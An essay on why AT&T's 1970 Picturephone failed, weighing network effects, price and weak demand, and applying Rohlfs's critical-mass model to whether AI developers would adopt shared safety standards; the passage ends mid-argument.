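# Why the Picturephone failed, and whether shared AI safety standards face the same problem

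## What the Picturephone was and how few people used it

The Picturephone was a video telephone that the Bell System put on sale in Pittsburgh on July 1, 1970. The Bell System was the group of companies under the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) that ran most telephone service in the United States. A subscriber could see the other person on a small black-and-white screen if that person also had a Picturephone. AT&T expected a hundred thousand sets by 1975. The number probably never passed five hundred, and the company gave up selling the service nationally in 1973.

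A common explanation for the Picturephone's failure is that people won't buy a video telephone when they have nobody to call with it. The same reasoning might apply to shared AI safety standards, since a company could hesitate to adopt a common test or audit while its rivals use their own or none. People who have studied the Picturephone disagree about whether this explains its failure, and much of the argument depends on what a set cost and whom its owner could see on it.

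### Booths before desk sets

Bell engineers showed reporters two-way video telephony as early as April 9, 1930, over a link between two buildings in Manhattan. *The Picturephone System* (Dorros, Crater and colleagues, 1971), a special issue of Bell's engineering journal, describes the slow work that followed. Between 1954 and 1956, a Bell Labs group tried a cheap version that sent one still picture every two seconds. They stopped after a demonstration because a disjointed series of faces did not improve a conversation the way a moving picture did. By 1960 Bell had a plan for a service with a moving picture, and in 1964 it exhibited the set its engineers had built for that service, the Mod I, at the New York World's Fair. Bell picked visitors at random, let them call each other between booths in the exhibit, and gave them a questionnaire. Fairgoers could also wait in line to talk for ten minutes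 with a stranger who was at Disneyland in California, according to BizTech's *AT&T Picturephone Helped Usher in the Video Conference Era* (2017).

Paid service began that June at public booths in Grand Central Terminal in New York, the National Geographic Society's building in Washington and the Prudential Building in Chicago. In the opening calls on June 24, Lady Bird Johnson, the president's wife, spoke from Washington to a Bell Labs scientist in New York, and two deaf teenagers in New York and Chicago read each other's lips, according to Bell's press captions reproduced in JKL Museum's *Picturephones*.

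A three-minute call cost $16 between Washington and New York and $27 between New York and Chicago, or about $126 and $212 in 2016 dollars. Callers had to book in advance, and the other person had to be in a booth in one of the other cities at that time, since the booths connected only to each other. Interest was lukewarm, according to an account repeated by BizTech, but the high prices made the booths a poor test of whether people wanted to see each other on the telephone. AT&T had closed all the booths by 1968.

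The more informative trials took place inside companies. In 1965 Bell put Mod I sets in 28 of its own laboratory offices and 35 more in the New York and Chicago offices of the Union Carbide Corporation. In February 1969 it began a trial of 41 improved sets, called the Mod II, at Westinghouse Electric, linking the company's offices in Pittsburgh and New York. Bell Labs' *The Picture of the Future*, a magazine issue published during the trial, reported that the users were enthusiastic. That may well be true, but each user could call 40 other sets, all belonging to colleagues, and no paying customer in Pittsburgh would have that many to call when the service opened.

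### How a set worked and what a call used up

The Mod II stood on a desk beside a push-button telephone. Its screen was about five inches across and showed about 250 lines, 30 times a second. The user sat about three feet away and spoke hands-free through a microphone in a small control pad. To make a video call, the user pressed # and then dialed the other person's normal telephone number. A mirror could swing out in front of the lens so that the camera showed a sheet of paper on the desk.

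Bell's engineers deliberately kept the picture below the standard of broadcast television. Crater, who wrote the article on standards in *The Picturephone System*, thought matching it would be "prodigal" and expected cost to limit the service's usefulness in its early years. The picture still needed one megahertz of bandwidth (the range of frequencies a signal takes up), about 300 times what the sound needed, according to an estimate in Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*.

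That ratio caused most of the expense. An ordinary telephone is connected to its local exchange by one pair of copper wires. A Picturephone used that pair for voice and needed two more, one for the outgoing picture and one for the incoming. High frequencies fade quickly in telephone cable, so Bell had to insert an equalizer, a device that compensates for the loss, about every mile along the extra pairs. The exchange also needed a separate switch for video. Between exchanges, Bell reserved six-wire lines for Picturephone traffic only, so even their voice pairs sat idle when nobody was making a video call.

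Beyond about six miles, the system converted the picture to digital form. Equipment at the near end measured the signal roughly two million times a second and recorded the change from each measurement to the next as a three-bit number, or six million bits a second. Equipment near the far end turned the stream back into a picture. Each conversion degraded the image a little, so the network plan allowed only one per call. The digital signal could travel almost any distance without further damage, but it used a lot of capacity. On one type of long-distance cable, two Picturephone signals displaced a block of 600 voice channels, so a single video call would have used the space of 300 ordinary conversations.

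More subscribers would have spread some of these costs. A modified exchange, for instance, could switch up to 3,200 video lines, and it needed the switch whether forty people used it or three thousand. The cost of extra wires and long-distance capacity would still have grown with use, because each new line needed its own wires and each long-distance call its own capacity.

### Pittsburgh, Chicago and the withdrawal

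On June 30, 1970, Peter Flaherty, the mayor of Pittsburgh, made the ceremonial first call to John Harper, the chairman of the aluminum company Alcoa, who was about a block away (Young, 2020, *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist*). Service opened the next day in the Golden Triangle, the city's downtown business district, with 38 sets at eight companies. Westinghouse, the largest customer, leased 12 of them, so an executive there could make video calls to 11 other sets in the company and 26 outside it.

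The first set cost $160 a month (about $1,005 in 2016 dollars), including 30 minutes of video calls. Further minutes cost 25 cents each, and an extra set on the same line added $50 a month. AT&T later cut the monthly charge to $75, with 45 minutes included, hoping to increase demand.

Alcoa found one use that did not depend on other subscribers. It built an information system that let employees look up stored data with the telephone's buttons and read the answer on the Picturephone screen, in a grid of 20 by 22 characters. Economists would call this stand-alone value, which is what an adopter gains even if nobody else adopts. Bell, however, had designed and priced the service mainly for conversation.

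AT&T had planned for far more than 38 sets. In 1969, Julius Molnar, the executive vice president of Bell Labs, predicted that the Picturephone would displace the existing means of communication before the turn of the century. AT&T's annual report for that year forecast a million sets by 1980, according to Bonhams' *Western Electric Company Picturephones, Mod II* (2019), an auction note for two surviving sets. The company's wording, quoted in NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II*, was a little more careful than most retellings. AT&T wrote that with "perhaps" a million sets in use, the service "may be a billion dollar business by 1980."

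The usual forecast for 1975 is 100,000 sets, which BizTech takes from a later AT&T account. Digital Trends gives 50,000 sets in 25 cities. The difference matters little because the service reached less than 1% of either figure.

Chicago got the service in 1971. A press caption from that year describes public sets at three downtown locations, from which passers-by could call the hosts of a morning television program. The editor of TELECOM Digest, an online newsletter, later recalled booths at the headquarters of Illinois Bell, the local Bell company, with speed-dial buttons for the shops that subscribed. A caller who pressed the button for a florist would see the clerk among the flowers. If this one person's memory is right, people who did not rent a set could still call a Chicago shop, which gave the shop a reason to subscribe that a Pittsburgh office lacked.

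AT&T stopped marketing the Picturephone nationally in 1973, though a few customers kept their sets for a while after that. According to a 2004 history of the video telephone by Steve Schnaars and Cliff Wymbs, which BizTech cites, AT&T spent half a billion dollars on research and development between 1966 and 1973. AT&T later used the Picturephone name for a video-meeting service with public rooms in large cities, but had closed several of the rooms by January 1985, as the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Phases Out Part of Its Video-Meeting Service* reported.

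### How many sets there were

The published counts seem to contradict each other, mainly because they mix up cities and mix up sets with customers.

| Date | Place | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1970 | Pittsburgh | 38 sets at eight companies | BizTech, drawing on AT&T |
| Mid-1971 | Pittsburgh | 33 sets | Invention & Technology |
| 1972 | Pittsburgh | 32 sets | Bonhams |
| Early 1973 | Chicago | 453, the peak | Bonhams |
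| July 1974 | Pittsburgh | 5 sets | BizTech, drawing on AT&T |

Picturephone service in Pittsburgh opened with 38 sets. Bonhams says 32 were sold during 1972 and fewer in the years before, which does not fit that opening total. Bell leased the sets to its customers, so 32 is more likely the number in service that year, and the Pittsburgh numbers would then show a plausible decline.

Sources disagree about what the peak of 453 sets covers. Bonhams assigns all of them to Chicago, while other accounts treat 453 as the national total. It cannot be a Pittsburgh figure, because Pittsburgh would then have gone from 32 sets to 453 within about a year and then to five. AT&T's account puts the national number only in the hundreds, with most of the sets in Chicago. The national peak was most likely between 450 and 500, with all but about thirty sets in Chicago. In a 1992 article quoted in NYU Poly Archives'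 *The PicturePhone*, A. Michael Noll, a former AT&T manager who wrote a good deal about the failure, recalled that the company had expected tens of thousands of sales and made a few hundred.

All of these accounts, including AT&T's, were written later, and some copy from others, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact figures. If the 453 were sets, there were far fewer separate customers. Pittsburgh's eight companies had nearly five sets each at the launch, and at that rate 453 sets would have belonged to fewer than a hundred firms. The number of firms is the figure that matters to someone wondering whether a supplier or client could take a video call.

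### What a Picturephone could and could not reach

Interoperability is the ability of separately made or separately run systems to work together. For example, customers of different mobile networks can call each other. The Picturephone was more interoperable than its reputation suggests, at least for sound. Subscribers kept their ordinary telephone and could use it to call any other telephone. A video call could also ring on a voice-only extension, such as a secretary's, though the caller saw a blank screen until somebody answered on a Picturephone.

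A Picturephone could send video only to another Picturephone. An ordinary telephone had no screen, and its line lacked the extra wires and the connection to a video switch. Callers also could not switch between voice and video during a call, so it helped to know beforehand who had a set.

The Picturephone service had no way to show a picture to the millions of people who already had a telephone. Rival formats had nothing to do with the Picturephone's low use. Bell ran the network, Western Electric built the sets, and a Bell technical reference of September 1970 set out how customers could connect their own equipment.

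It also seems likely that AT&T never opened a Picturephone link between cities to ordinary subscribers. Bell had linked Pittsburgh and New York for the Westinghouse trial, and afterwards AT&T announced commercial service "in and between Pittsburgh and Manhattan" for mid-1970, as the Telephone Museum's *On This Day in Telephone History February 3rd 1969* records. But Invention & Technology reports that AT&T only promised long-distance service in 1970, and difficulties at New York Telephone, the local Bell company, slowed the plans. The evidence for later years is thin. In *Re: Bell Divestiture*, an internet forum post, Bonomi remembered that the picture worked only on local calls, but gave no source. If there was no link, even the few hundred sets of 1973 did not form one network, and a subscriber in Pittsburgh gained nothing when more people in Chicago signed up.

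### The question for AI safety standards

A product or standard has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. Each new Picturephone in downtown Pittsburgh gave existing subscribers one more person they could see. Such a product may need a critical mass, the number of adopters above which adoption grows by itself and below which it collapses. Because the Picturephone was interoperable with ordinary telephones, early buyers could still talk to everyone with a telephone and lost only money by buying early. But the picture, which cost extra, was worth little without other buyers, unless the customer had a use like Alcoa's.

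Three kinds of shared AI safety standard can be compared to the Picturephone. The companies that would have to adopt them are mainly frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

An evaluation protocol is an agreed way to test a model and report the result. For example, two developers might ask their models the same two hundred questions about breaking into computer networks, allow the same tools and number of attempts, and publish the share each model answered correctly.

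An incident-reporting format is an agreed set of definitions and fields for recording cases where an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. It could be as simple as a form with boxes for the model's name and what it did, plus a rule about what counts as a near miss.

An audit standard is a set of agreed criteria that an outside party uses to check a developer's safety practices. For example, it might require the auditor to see written evidence that someone with the power to stop a release read the test results before it went out.

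A developer can adopt any of these alone, just as a company in Pittsburgh could rent a single Picturephone. Would doing so be worthwhile on its own, or only once the developer's rivals had done the same? If developers do hold back, is it because others have not joined, or would they stay out anyway? Customers may have stayed away from the Picturephone regardless of how many others had one, because of its price or because they did not want to be seen.

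## Three explanations of the Picturephone's failure

In their 2004 history of the video telephone, Steve Schnaars and Cliff Wymbs gave five reasons why the Picturephone failed. It cost too much, the economy was weak, too few other people had one, it met no real need, and people disliked the idea of being watched during a call. Most other writers pick one or two of these and treat the rest as minor.

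The five reasons amount to three explanations. Customers may have had too few people to call. They may have gained too little from seeing the people they did call. Or they may have wanted the service but found it too expensive, especially while the economy was weak and the network was unfinished.

### Too few people to call

The economist Jeffrey Rohlfs used the Picturephone as a case study in *Bandwagon effects in high-technology industries* (2001). "Bandwagon effect" is another name for a network effect. Rohlfs had set out the theory in a 1974 paper on communications services, and the Picturephone fits it well because the first subscriber had no one to video call.

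Jeffrey Funk builds on Rohlfs's book in *New Industry Formation, Inverse Demand Curves and the Rewiring of Networks* (2006). He lists AT&T's service, digital audio tape and the mini-disc among the products that lost their users because they never reached a critical mass. With most new products, a few keen buyers will pay a high price early on, which keeps the seller going until costs come down. Funk argues that a product with no value on its own has no such buyers. However much people like the idea of video calls, they won't pay much for them until there are other users to call.

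The critical mass also depends on the price. Suppose, for illustration, that a manager would pay $4 a month for each person he could call by video. At AT&T's opening charge of $160 a month, he would need 40 people to call before the service was worth the price, and at the later charge of $75 he would need 19. A high price and a shortage of people to call therefore make each other worse.

If the shortage was the main problem, people should have kept using the Picturephone wherever all their regular contacts had one. A shrinking network should also have kept shrinking, because each customer who left would have given the others less reason to stay. Pittsburgh went from 38 sets to five in four years, which looks like that kind of collapse, but the same thing would have happened if customers had tried the service and not liked it.

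Funk's history of the ordinary telephone suggests that a product can sometimes succeed even when its network is small. From 1877, two companies leased more than 3,000 telephones, connected in pairs, to stockbrokers, newspapers, hotels and other heavy users of the telegraph. The lines that American farmers later built for themselves typically had fewer than 25 subscribers, yet by 1920 telephones were more common in the countryside than in the cities. A farmer without one of these lines had no telephone, whereas an executive in Pittsburgh without a Picturephone could still ring the same people. Even customers who could reach many other Picturephone users would therefore pay for the service only if a video call was worth a good deal more to them than a voice call.

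### Too little reason to see or be seen

A. Michael Noll, the former AT&T manager, wrote in *Anatomy of a failure* (1992) that the reasons for the failure had "little to do with either technology or cost." He thought the service added little value over a telephone call, and perhaps had negative value for some users. Noll had designed the Picturephone booth for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and he admitted that the technology had charmed him too.

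*Videophone*, a New York Times article from January 1992, gave the psychological explanation: "The old picturephone failed because people simply didn't want it" (quoted by NYU Poly Archives). The picture spoiled the intimacy of two voices on a line, and callers had to think about how they looked and stay in front of the camera.

Noll also said that AT&T's early research had found a business need for sending graphics, which the fax machine had since met. Bell had instead counted on demand for seeing faces. Julius Molnar of Bell Labs wrote in 1969 that newcomers expected to use the Picturephone for showing objects and documents, but that regular users found its chief value in seeing the other person. The regular users he cited made calls between Bell Labs and AT&T's headquarters.

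Bell's engineers designed the set for faces, and it displayed text particularly poorly, according to Carey and Elton's *When Media Are New* (2010), a history of how people took up new communication services. In the early 1970s, the Swedish manufacturer L. M. Ericsson tested a videophone designed for objects and documents instead. It had some success in trials, but Ericsson decided that a launch was not worthwhile. Even if Noll was right that businesses cared more about documents than faces, a document version of the Picturephone might not have sold.

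Noll's best-known evidence came from shows of hands at his lectures. Some people said they would like to see the person on the other end of the telephone, but very few wanted that person to see them. When he asked who would pay extra not to have video if it became standard, a number of people raised their hands.

These polls are weak evidence. In the article, Noll gave no counts beyond saying that he had asked hundreds of people over several years. They answered in front of one another, and most had presumably never used a video telephone. He polled lecture audiences around 1990, so their answers do little to explain why a company in Pittsburgh gave up its sets in 1972. Schnaars and Wymbs mention an informal survey in which some people said they would pay to avoid video, but that is probably Noll's own poll and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

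Bell's published research was more encouraging. Nearly 700 people filled in its questionnaire after trying the Mod I in 1964. Most rated the device highly, and 45% saw a need for one at home. Noll complained that once top management had committed itself to a product, people inside the company would distort such findings to show only the good news. That could help explain why AT&T expected 100,000 sets. But the 1964 answers could mislead even without distortion, because people at a fair had just enjoyed a free novelty and Bell had not asked them to pay $160 a month.

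### Too expensive and unfinished

AT&T blamed the price, saying in an account quoted by BizTech that "the huge costs drove away" business customers. The strongest argument for this explanation is that the people with the most reason to want a picture could not get one. A grandmother who wanted to see a grandchild in another city was unlikely to spend $160 a month on it, and AT&T probably never opened the link between cities that she would have needed.

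If price was the main obstacle, a lower price should have brought in customers. AT&T cut the monthly charge by more than half, but every later count for Pittsburgh is below the opening 38. Chicago did reach more than 400 sets by early 1973, so the cut may have helped there. The weak economy looks like a smaller factor. The United States was in recession when service opened and was growing again by 1971, but Pittsburgh's numbers did not recover.

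Later events allow better tests. The table shows roughly what should have happened in three situations if each obstacle had been the main one.

| Main obstacle | Every colleague has a set | A cheaper set that few people own | Free video on devices people already have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few people to call | People keep using it | It fails | It spreads |
| Too little value | People stop using it | It fails | Few people bother |
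| Price | People use it if someone else pays | It sells better | It spreads |

### Groups in which everyone had a set

Employees of large companies such as Alcoa and Westinghouse could call each other however few outsiders subscribed. Bell Labs expected large corporations to be the first customers for this reason, and called the executives of a company with several offices a natural "community." These companies look like a good test, but the evidence from them is thin. AT&T's account of Alcoa describes the system for looking up stored data, but not how often colleagues called each other. It shows only that the company went to some trouble to use the screen for something other than faces. The report that Westinghouse users were enthusiastic came from Bell, which was about to sell them the service.

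Carey and Elton describe two trials outside ordinary offices that are more informative. In Phoenix, Arizona, AT&T and a federal law-enforcement agency paid for a Picturephone network that linked the courts, probation officers, the jail and its annex, and the public defender's office. The busiest link ran between the jail annex and the public defender. Lawyers visited their clients as often as before and also talked to them by Picturephone. When the trial ended, the city was willing to pay to keep the system, but AT&T had already decided that the Picturephone had no commercial future.

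Staff in a Chicago hospital system used their Picturephones mainly as a hotline, and the sets were removed on the day the government funding stopped. A shortage of people to call does not easily explain the trial's outcome, since the network had linked the people who were supposed to need it. Phoenix is equally hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody had a use for the picture. Whether people wanted the picture seems to have depended heavily on the work they did.

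The best test came twenty years later, at a research company with two sites about 50 miles apart. In *Varieties of Social Influence*, Kraut, Rice and colleagues (1998) followed two video telephone systems there, Cruiser and MTS, for 18 months from November 1991. The systems ran on the same computers, cameras and monitors and did nearly the same things. Departments paid the bills, so employees didn't have to worry about price. A caller on one system could not reach a colleague who was running only the other.

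Each system began with about 18 active users and grew for a while. Then Cruiser climbed to about 80 and MTS fell to none, even though MTS had started two months earlier. Many people who joined later never tried MTS, so a bad experience with it can't be why they didn't use it.

The researchers also tried to predict how many calls each person would make in a two-week period. The person's job and other characteristics, along with how long video had been available, accounted for 37% of the variation in Cruiser use. Adding the number of people who had used each system in the previous two weeks raised the figure to 51%. Employees called more on Cruiser when more people were using it and less when more people were using MTS. People whose jobs involved a lot of communication used both systems more.

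This is good evidence for a network effect, with some complications. Cruiser's developers put more work into advertising, recruiting and training than their rivals did. A colleague who starts using a system is one more person to call but also sets an example, and Kraut and colleagues could not fully separate the two influences. The typical user was a 35-year-old with a master's degree in engineering or computer science, and may have been unusually willing to try video.

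The result is still a problem for Noll's argument. Given free equipment and enough colleagues to call, many employees kept making video calls, and the trial's budget limited the number of users more than demand did. *Prospects for video telephony* (1995), a direct reply to Noll, had already cited sustained use in field trials, and its abstract begins, "Noll overstates the case." But neither trial users nor their departments had to choose, as AT&T's customers did, between paying $160 a month and using an ordinary telephone.

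### The VideoPhone 2500

AT&T tried again in 1992 with the VideoPhone 2500, a color set for the home. It plugged into an ordinary telephone socket, so the buyer needed no extra wires and the exchange needed no video switch. This avoided much of the problem of the Picturephone's unfinished network. The set also had a lens shutter and a mode that let users see the other caller without being seen, which Noll's audiences had said they wanted, although the other caller still had to agree to appear.

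The set cost $1,499, according to *The Videophone* (Ackerman, Chen and colleagues, 1992), an assessment prepared shortly before the launch. Its screen measured 3.3 inches diagonally and showed at most ten pictures a second, or only about two when the user chose the sharpest image. The Picturephone had shown 30. Ackerman and colleagues thought picture quality and price would probably matter most to the new set's success.

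The VideoPhone 2500 sold poorly. The picture was useless unless the other person had a VideoPhone too, and price cuts and rentals did not rescue it, as Poly Archives' *The Videophone 2500* recounts. Noll had predicted the failure in January, but anyone who thought the problem was the price or the lack of other owners would have predicted it too.

One clue is that AT&T advertised the set to families, such as a grandmother in Los Angeles with grandchildren on the East Coast. A family like that needed only two sets, whether or not anyone else had one. If few families bought a pair, the most likely reasons are that $3,000 was too much or the small, jerky picture wasn't worth having. A shortage of other owners is a weaker explanation for families than for an office in Pittsburgh.

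The technical standards of the early 1990s provided another test. Until then, companies often couldn't connect their video meeting rooms to those of other companies, because manufacturers used incompatible equipment and the long-distance networks weren't connected. An international standard and a public digital telephone network largely solved this, and Carey and Elton report that sales of meeting-room equipment then rose substantially. The same changes made little difference to videophones. Being able to reach more people seems to have helped mainly where companies already had some use for video.

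### Free video on devices people already owned

By the mid-2000s, anyone with a computer and a broadband connection could add a webcam for $50 to $100 and make video calls for free. Yet in 2010 Carey and Elton still judged that videophones of every kind mattered very little for general communication. This suggests that price was not the whole explanation, but the evidence is not very strong, because the free services could not connect to one another, both people had to be online, and the picture was worse than the Picturephone's in 1970.

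Carey and Elton also drew on laboratory research suggesting that for many business purposes a voice call worked as well as video. They predicted that most business demand would stay low "however inexpensive and well designed the system." They were wrong, as video calling is now routine for businesses and households. Berkeley Research Group's *Nervous System* partly credits the pandemic, because limits on meeting in person helped people get over their reluctance. Earlier crises, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the SARS outbreak, had produced only short-lived rises in videoconferencing. By 2020 far more people had a camera and a screen, which may be why the habit lasted this time.

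Noll's broadest claim, that "there is no need for face-to-face telecommunication," has turned out to be wrong. The 1995 reply to him predicted that people at home would use video mainly for routine social calls, which has proved much more accurate. His narrower claim, that the businesses of 1970 got little from the Picturephone, could still be true. The first subscribers were all in downtown Pittsburgh, and many could presumably have walked to each other's offices.

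The success of video calling doesn't settle whether price or a shortage of people to call was the bigger obstacle, because smartphones removed both at once. People bought smartphones for other reasons and got a camera with them. By the time they wanted to make a video call, most of the people they knew had one too. *Watch the first (commercial) videoconference, which took place 50 years ago*, ISPR's repost of a 2020 article, names cost as a possible reason for the Picturephone's failure and says the idea also had to wait until computers, smartphones and tablets were everywhere.

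### Whether it was a failure

The historian Kenneth Lipartito questioned whether "failure" was the right word. In *Picturephone and the information age* (2003), he treated innovation as a slow social process in which a company wins over users and creates a platform or standard for later products. He described the idea behind the Picturephone as "a single network for multiple media," as quoted in *Picturephones, were they true?* (2003), a reader's summary of the article. Lipartito wrote that when such a project fails, "others continue along the same road," a line that Poly Archives' *Illusion of Failure* repeats.

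This explanation has some merit. Bell planned for its video network to carry computer data as well as faces, and Alcoa's system was an early example. The failure also had a useful effect in Britain, where the Post Office had been counting on its own videophone to bring in new traffic. When the American results ended that hope, the Post Office revived a neglected plan to let people look up information on a television screen over the telephone line. The plan became Prestel, an early online service for the public, which opened in London in 1979.

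It is harder to show that the Picturephone led to modern video calling. AT&T's later video-meeting service used entirely different technology, and Carey and Elton suspect that the name was the only useful thing the company salvaged. Today's video calls travel over the Internet, which grew mainly out of government-funded computer networks. People who later built video services had the same aim as the Picturephone's developers, but that doesn't mean the Picturephone helped them achieve it sooner.

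Lipartito's argument also doesn't explain why customers gave up their sets. It does limit the other three explanations to one product, which AT&T offered to subscribers in only two cities. This weakens Noll's explanation most, because he treated a series of failed videophones as evidence that people would never want them. Lipartito's argument fits better with the idea of critical mass, since he stressed the need to attract "an initial group of enthusiasts." The claim in the reader's summary that AT&T never aimed at a specific group isn't quite right. Bell planned to start with large corporations, though they may not have been very enthusiastic.

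### Which explanations survive

All three explanations are plausible as partial causes, but none explains the failure well alone. A shortage of people to call doesn't explain why the Chicago hospital lost interest or why families didn't buy VideoPhones in pairs. Noll's view that people had no use for the picture doesn't fit the evidence from Phoenix and the research company, or the use of video calls today. Price was probably enough to deter households in 1970, but cheaper sets failed too, and free webcam calls took years to catch on.

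The most likely explanation is that businesses found video calls only slightly better than voice calls and could make too few of them to justify $160 a month. More subscribers would have helped, but it is much less clear that they would have been enough. The Picturephone is therefore not a clear example of a product that people wanted but went without only because others hadn't joined.

The evidence doesn't show more exactly how much each cause contributed, because price, picture quality and the number of people a user could call usually changed together. Records of early customers' internal calls would help. If Westinghouse's executives were still making video calls to each other every day when the company gave up its sets, price would be the most likely main reason it did so. If they had stopped after the first month, Noll would have been right about them.

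## The view that shared standards stall until enough developers join

The Picturephone probably failed only partly because users had too few people to call, but this explanation has the best-developed theory behind it. If the theory also applies to AI, a safety standard could fail even if every developer would be glad to share it, because each would reasonably wait for the others to join first. The solution would be to get enough developers to join at about the same time, after which the rest would follow without pressure.

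### Rohlfs's theory of a new communications service

Jeffrey Rohlfs, a member of the technical staff at Bell Labs, published *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service* in 1974, a year after AT&T stopped marketing the Picturephone nationally. His main example of a new service was video communication. He worked from assumptions about customers rather than sales records, so the paper shows how a video telephone could fail for lack of users but doesn't show that the Picturephone failed for that reason.

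Rohlfs called a group of subscribers an equilibrium if, at the current price, everyone in the group wants to stay and everyone outside it wants to stay out. Most products have only one such group, the people who think the product is worth the price. A communications service can have several. Suppose each person wants the service only if at least three of their five main contacts have it. Having no subscribers is then an equilibrium, because nobody's contacts have the service, and so is having everyone subscribe. Even a seller who knew every customer's tastes couldn't tell which of the two to expect.

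The economist Richard Schmalensee gave an even smaller example in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook* (2011). Four people form two pairs, and each person cares only about talking to his partner. If the price is low enough, there are four equilibria: nobody subscribes, one pair does, the other pair does, or all four do.

Rohlfs therefore separated a service's viability from its start-up problem. A service is viable if some group of subscribers would keep paying enough to cover its costs. The start-up problem is how to get from no subscribers to such a group. A viable service can still fail if the seller never solves the start-up problem.

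Rohlfs made some strong assumptions. He assumed that customers rent by the month and can leave at no cost, so they consider only who has the service now. He also assumed that they don't agree to join together, and that the service is worthless to anyone who has it alone. He admitted that some customers might have another use for the equipment, as Alcoa did with its system for looking up stored data.

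### The model at the Picturephone's prices

In the simplest version, people care how many others subscribe but not who they are. Let *f* be the share of the population that subscribes, and let *w* be what a particular person would pay each month if everyone subscribed. The service is then worth *w* times *f* per month to that person. Suppose *w* is spread evenly across the population from 0 to a maximum of *W*, and the monthly price is *p*.

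A person subscribes if *wf* is at least *p*, which means that *w* must be at least *p*/*f*. The share of people who meet this condition is 1 − *p*/(*fW*). The network stops growing or shrinking when that share equals *f*, which gives:

*f*(1 − *f*) = *p*/*W*

AT&T's opening charge was $160 a month. Nobody measured *W*, the amount the keenest customer would have paid each month to be able to see everyone. If it was $1,000, then *p*/*W* is 0.16, and the equation has two solutions, 20% and 80%. A network with no subscribers is also stable.

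The lower solution, 20%, is the critical mass. Suppose AT&T had signed up the keenest 19% of the population. The service would have been worth at least $160 only to people whose *w* was above about $842, who made up just under 16% of the population. Once the others had left, even the keenest customer would have valued the service at only $158, and everyone would have given it up. If AT&T had started with 25% instead, 36% would have wanted the service, then 56%, then 71%, and the network would have kept growing toward 80%.

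A lower price makes the network much easier to start. At $80, close to the $75 that AT&T later charged, the critical mass falls to about 9% and the stable size rises to about 91%.

If the price is too high relative to *W*, early recruits make no difference. The left side of the equation reaches its maximum of one quarter when half the population subscribes. If the price is more than a quarter of *W*, the equation therefore has no solution and no network of any size survives. At a price of $160, *W* has to be at least $640.

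| Monthly price | Assumed *W* | Critical mass | Stable size |
|---|---|---|---|
| $160 | $1,000 | 20% | 80% |
| $80 | $1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| $160 | $700 | 35% | 65% |
| $160 | $600 | None | No network survives |
| $80 | $600 | 16% | 84% |

If *W* is $600, the price is $160, and everyone has a Picturephone, 73% of people would think it worth the money. The other 27% would leave, which would make the service less useful to those who stayed. Only 64% would then want it, then 58%, and eventually nobody. In the model, this case represents a mild form of Noll's explanation that people had too little use for the picture. It is mild because most people would have paid for a Picturephone if everyone else had kept one.

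Price and value enter the equation only as a ratio, so halving the value customers place on video calls would have the same effect as doubling the price. Sales figures alone therefore can't separate the two explanations.

### Ways to get a service started

The most direct remedy Rohlfs considered was to give the service free to a chosen group for a limited time. The group would have to be larger than the critical mass. "Half measures are worse than useless," he wrote, because members of a smaller group would drop the service once the seller began to charge. With *W* at $1,000, AT&T would have had to give sets to more than a fifth of the population it hoped to serve.

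A seller could also start with a low price and raise it as the network grew. If AT&T had set the monthly charge at $200 times the share of people subscribing, the price would have been $2 when 1% subscribed, $20 at 10%, and $160 at 80%. The value of the service would have risen in step with the price, so anyone whose *w* was above $200 would have gained by joining at any stage and staying. Those people make up 80% of the population, which is the stable size. AT&T instead started with a high price and cut it later.

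AT&T might have had good reason not to try the cheaper start. Every Picturephone line needed its own extra wires, so the company would have lost money on nearly every early customer. Rohlfs warned that the promotional costs could be "ruinous (albeit temporary)." A seller also doesn't know *W* before launch, and Schmalensee called the assumption that a seller does know it "extremely unrealistic." If *W* had been $600, AT&T could have subsidized cheap service for years and still never been able to charge $160.

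A seller can reduce the problem by starting with people who already talk to each other. If customers fall into groups that communicate mainly among themselves, each group has its own critical mass, and signing up a fifth of one company's managers is far easier than signing up a fifth of a city. Schmalensee noted that Facebook spread this way, university by university. Bell's plan to begin with large corporations followed the same logic, although many of the people an executive needed to reach presumably worked elsewhere.

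The smallest useful group is two people who each think calls to the other are worth the full price. They can agree to subscribe together. Rohlfs thought such pairs probably accounted for much of the telephone's early success, which fits Funk's history of telephones leased in pairs. But he expected that getting even six to eight people to agree on a joint purchase could be difficult, and the number of frontier developers is not much larger than that.

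### Ten developers and one standard

Suppose ten AI developers are each deciding whether to adopt the same evaluation protocol. Adopting it costs a developer 10, in staff time and delayed releases. The developer gains 4 even if nobody else adopts, perhaps because the tests reveal faults it can fix. It gains another 1 for each other developer that adopts, because it can compare its results with those of one more rival. These numbers are invented for illustration.

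| Other members | Benefit of joining | Gain after the cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −6 |
| 3 | 7 | −3 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 9 | 13 | 3 |

A developer needs six other members to break even. If none of the ten developers has joined, the first to join would lose 6, so none of them joins. If all ten have joined, each gains 3 and would lose that gain by leaving, so they all stay. Both outcomes are stable, but every developer prefers the one in which all ten join.

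With exactly six members, the outcome depends on who moves first. Each member has only five others, so each loses 1 and would like to leave. A developer outside would have six others if it joined, and would break even. If it joins before anyone leaves, the seven members can stay without loss and the remaining three developers gain by joining too. If a member leaves first, the rest have more reason to leave. Rohlfs pointed out that the result for a telephone service can likewise depend on whether unhappy subscribers quit before interested newcomers sign up.

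The developers have some advantages over the Picturephone's customers. The standard has some value to a developer even if no one else adopts it, and the higher that value, the fewer partners each developer needs. If the tests were worth 10 on their own, there would be no critical mass to reach. Cutting the cost from 10 to 7 would reduce the number of partners needed from six to three.

The ten could also promise to join as soon as six others had made the same promise, so that none of them risked joining alone. A government or charity could get a similar result by guaranteeing to cover any member's losses. If the developers believed the guarantee, they would all join and the guarantor would never have to pay.

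All this assumes that only members benefit when others join. If outsiders benefited just as much, a developer would do better to stay out no matter how many others had joined, and neither the promise nor the guarantee would be enough to persuade it to join.

### The case for seeing AI standards this way

An early version of this argument appears in Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), a report from the University of Oxford. Cihon used the telephone to explain what he called network standards. People want their telephones to work with everyone else's, so an institution may have to set the standard but doesn't have to enforce it. He contrasted these with enforced standards, such as pollution limits, which each firm would rather ignore while others obey.

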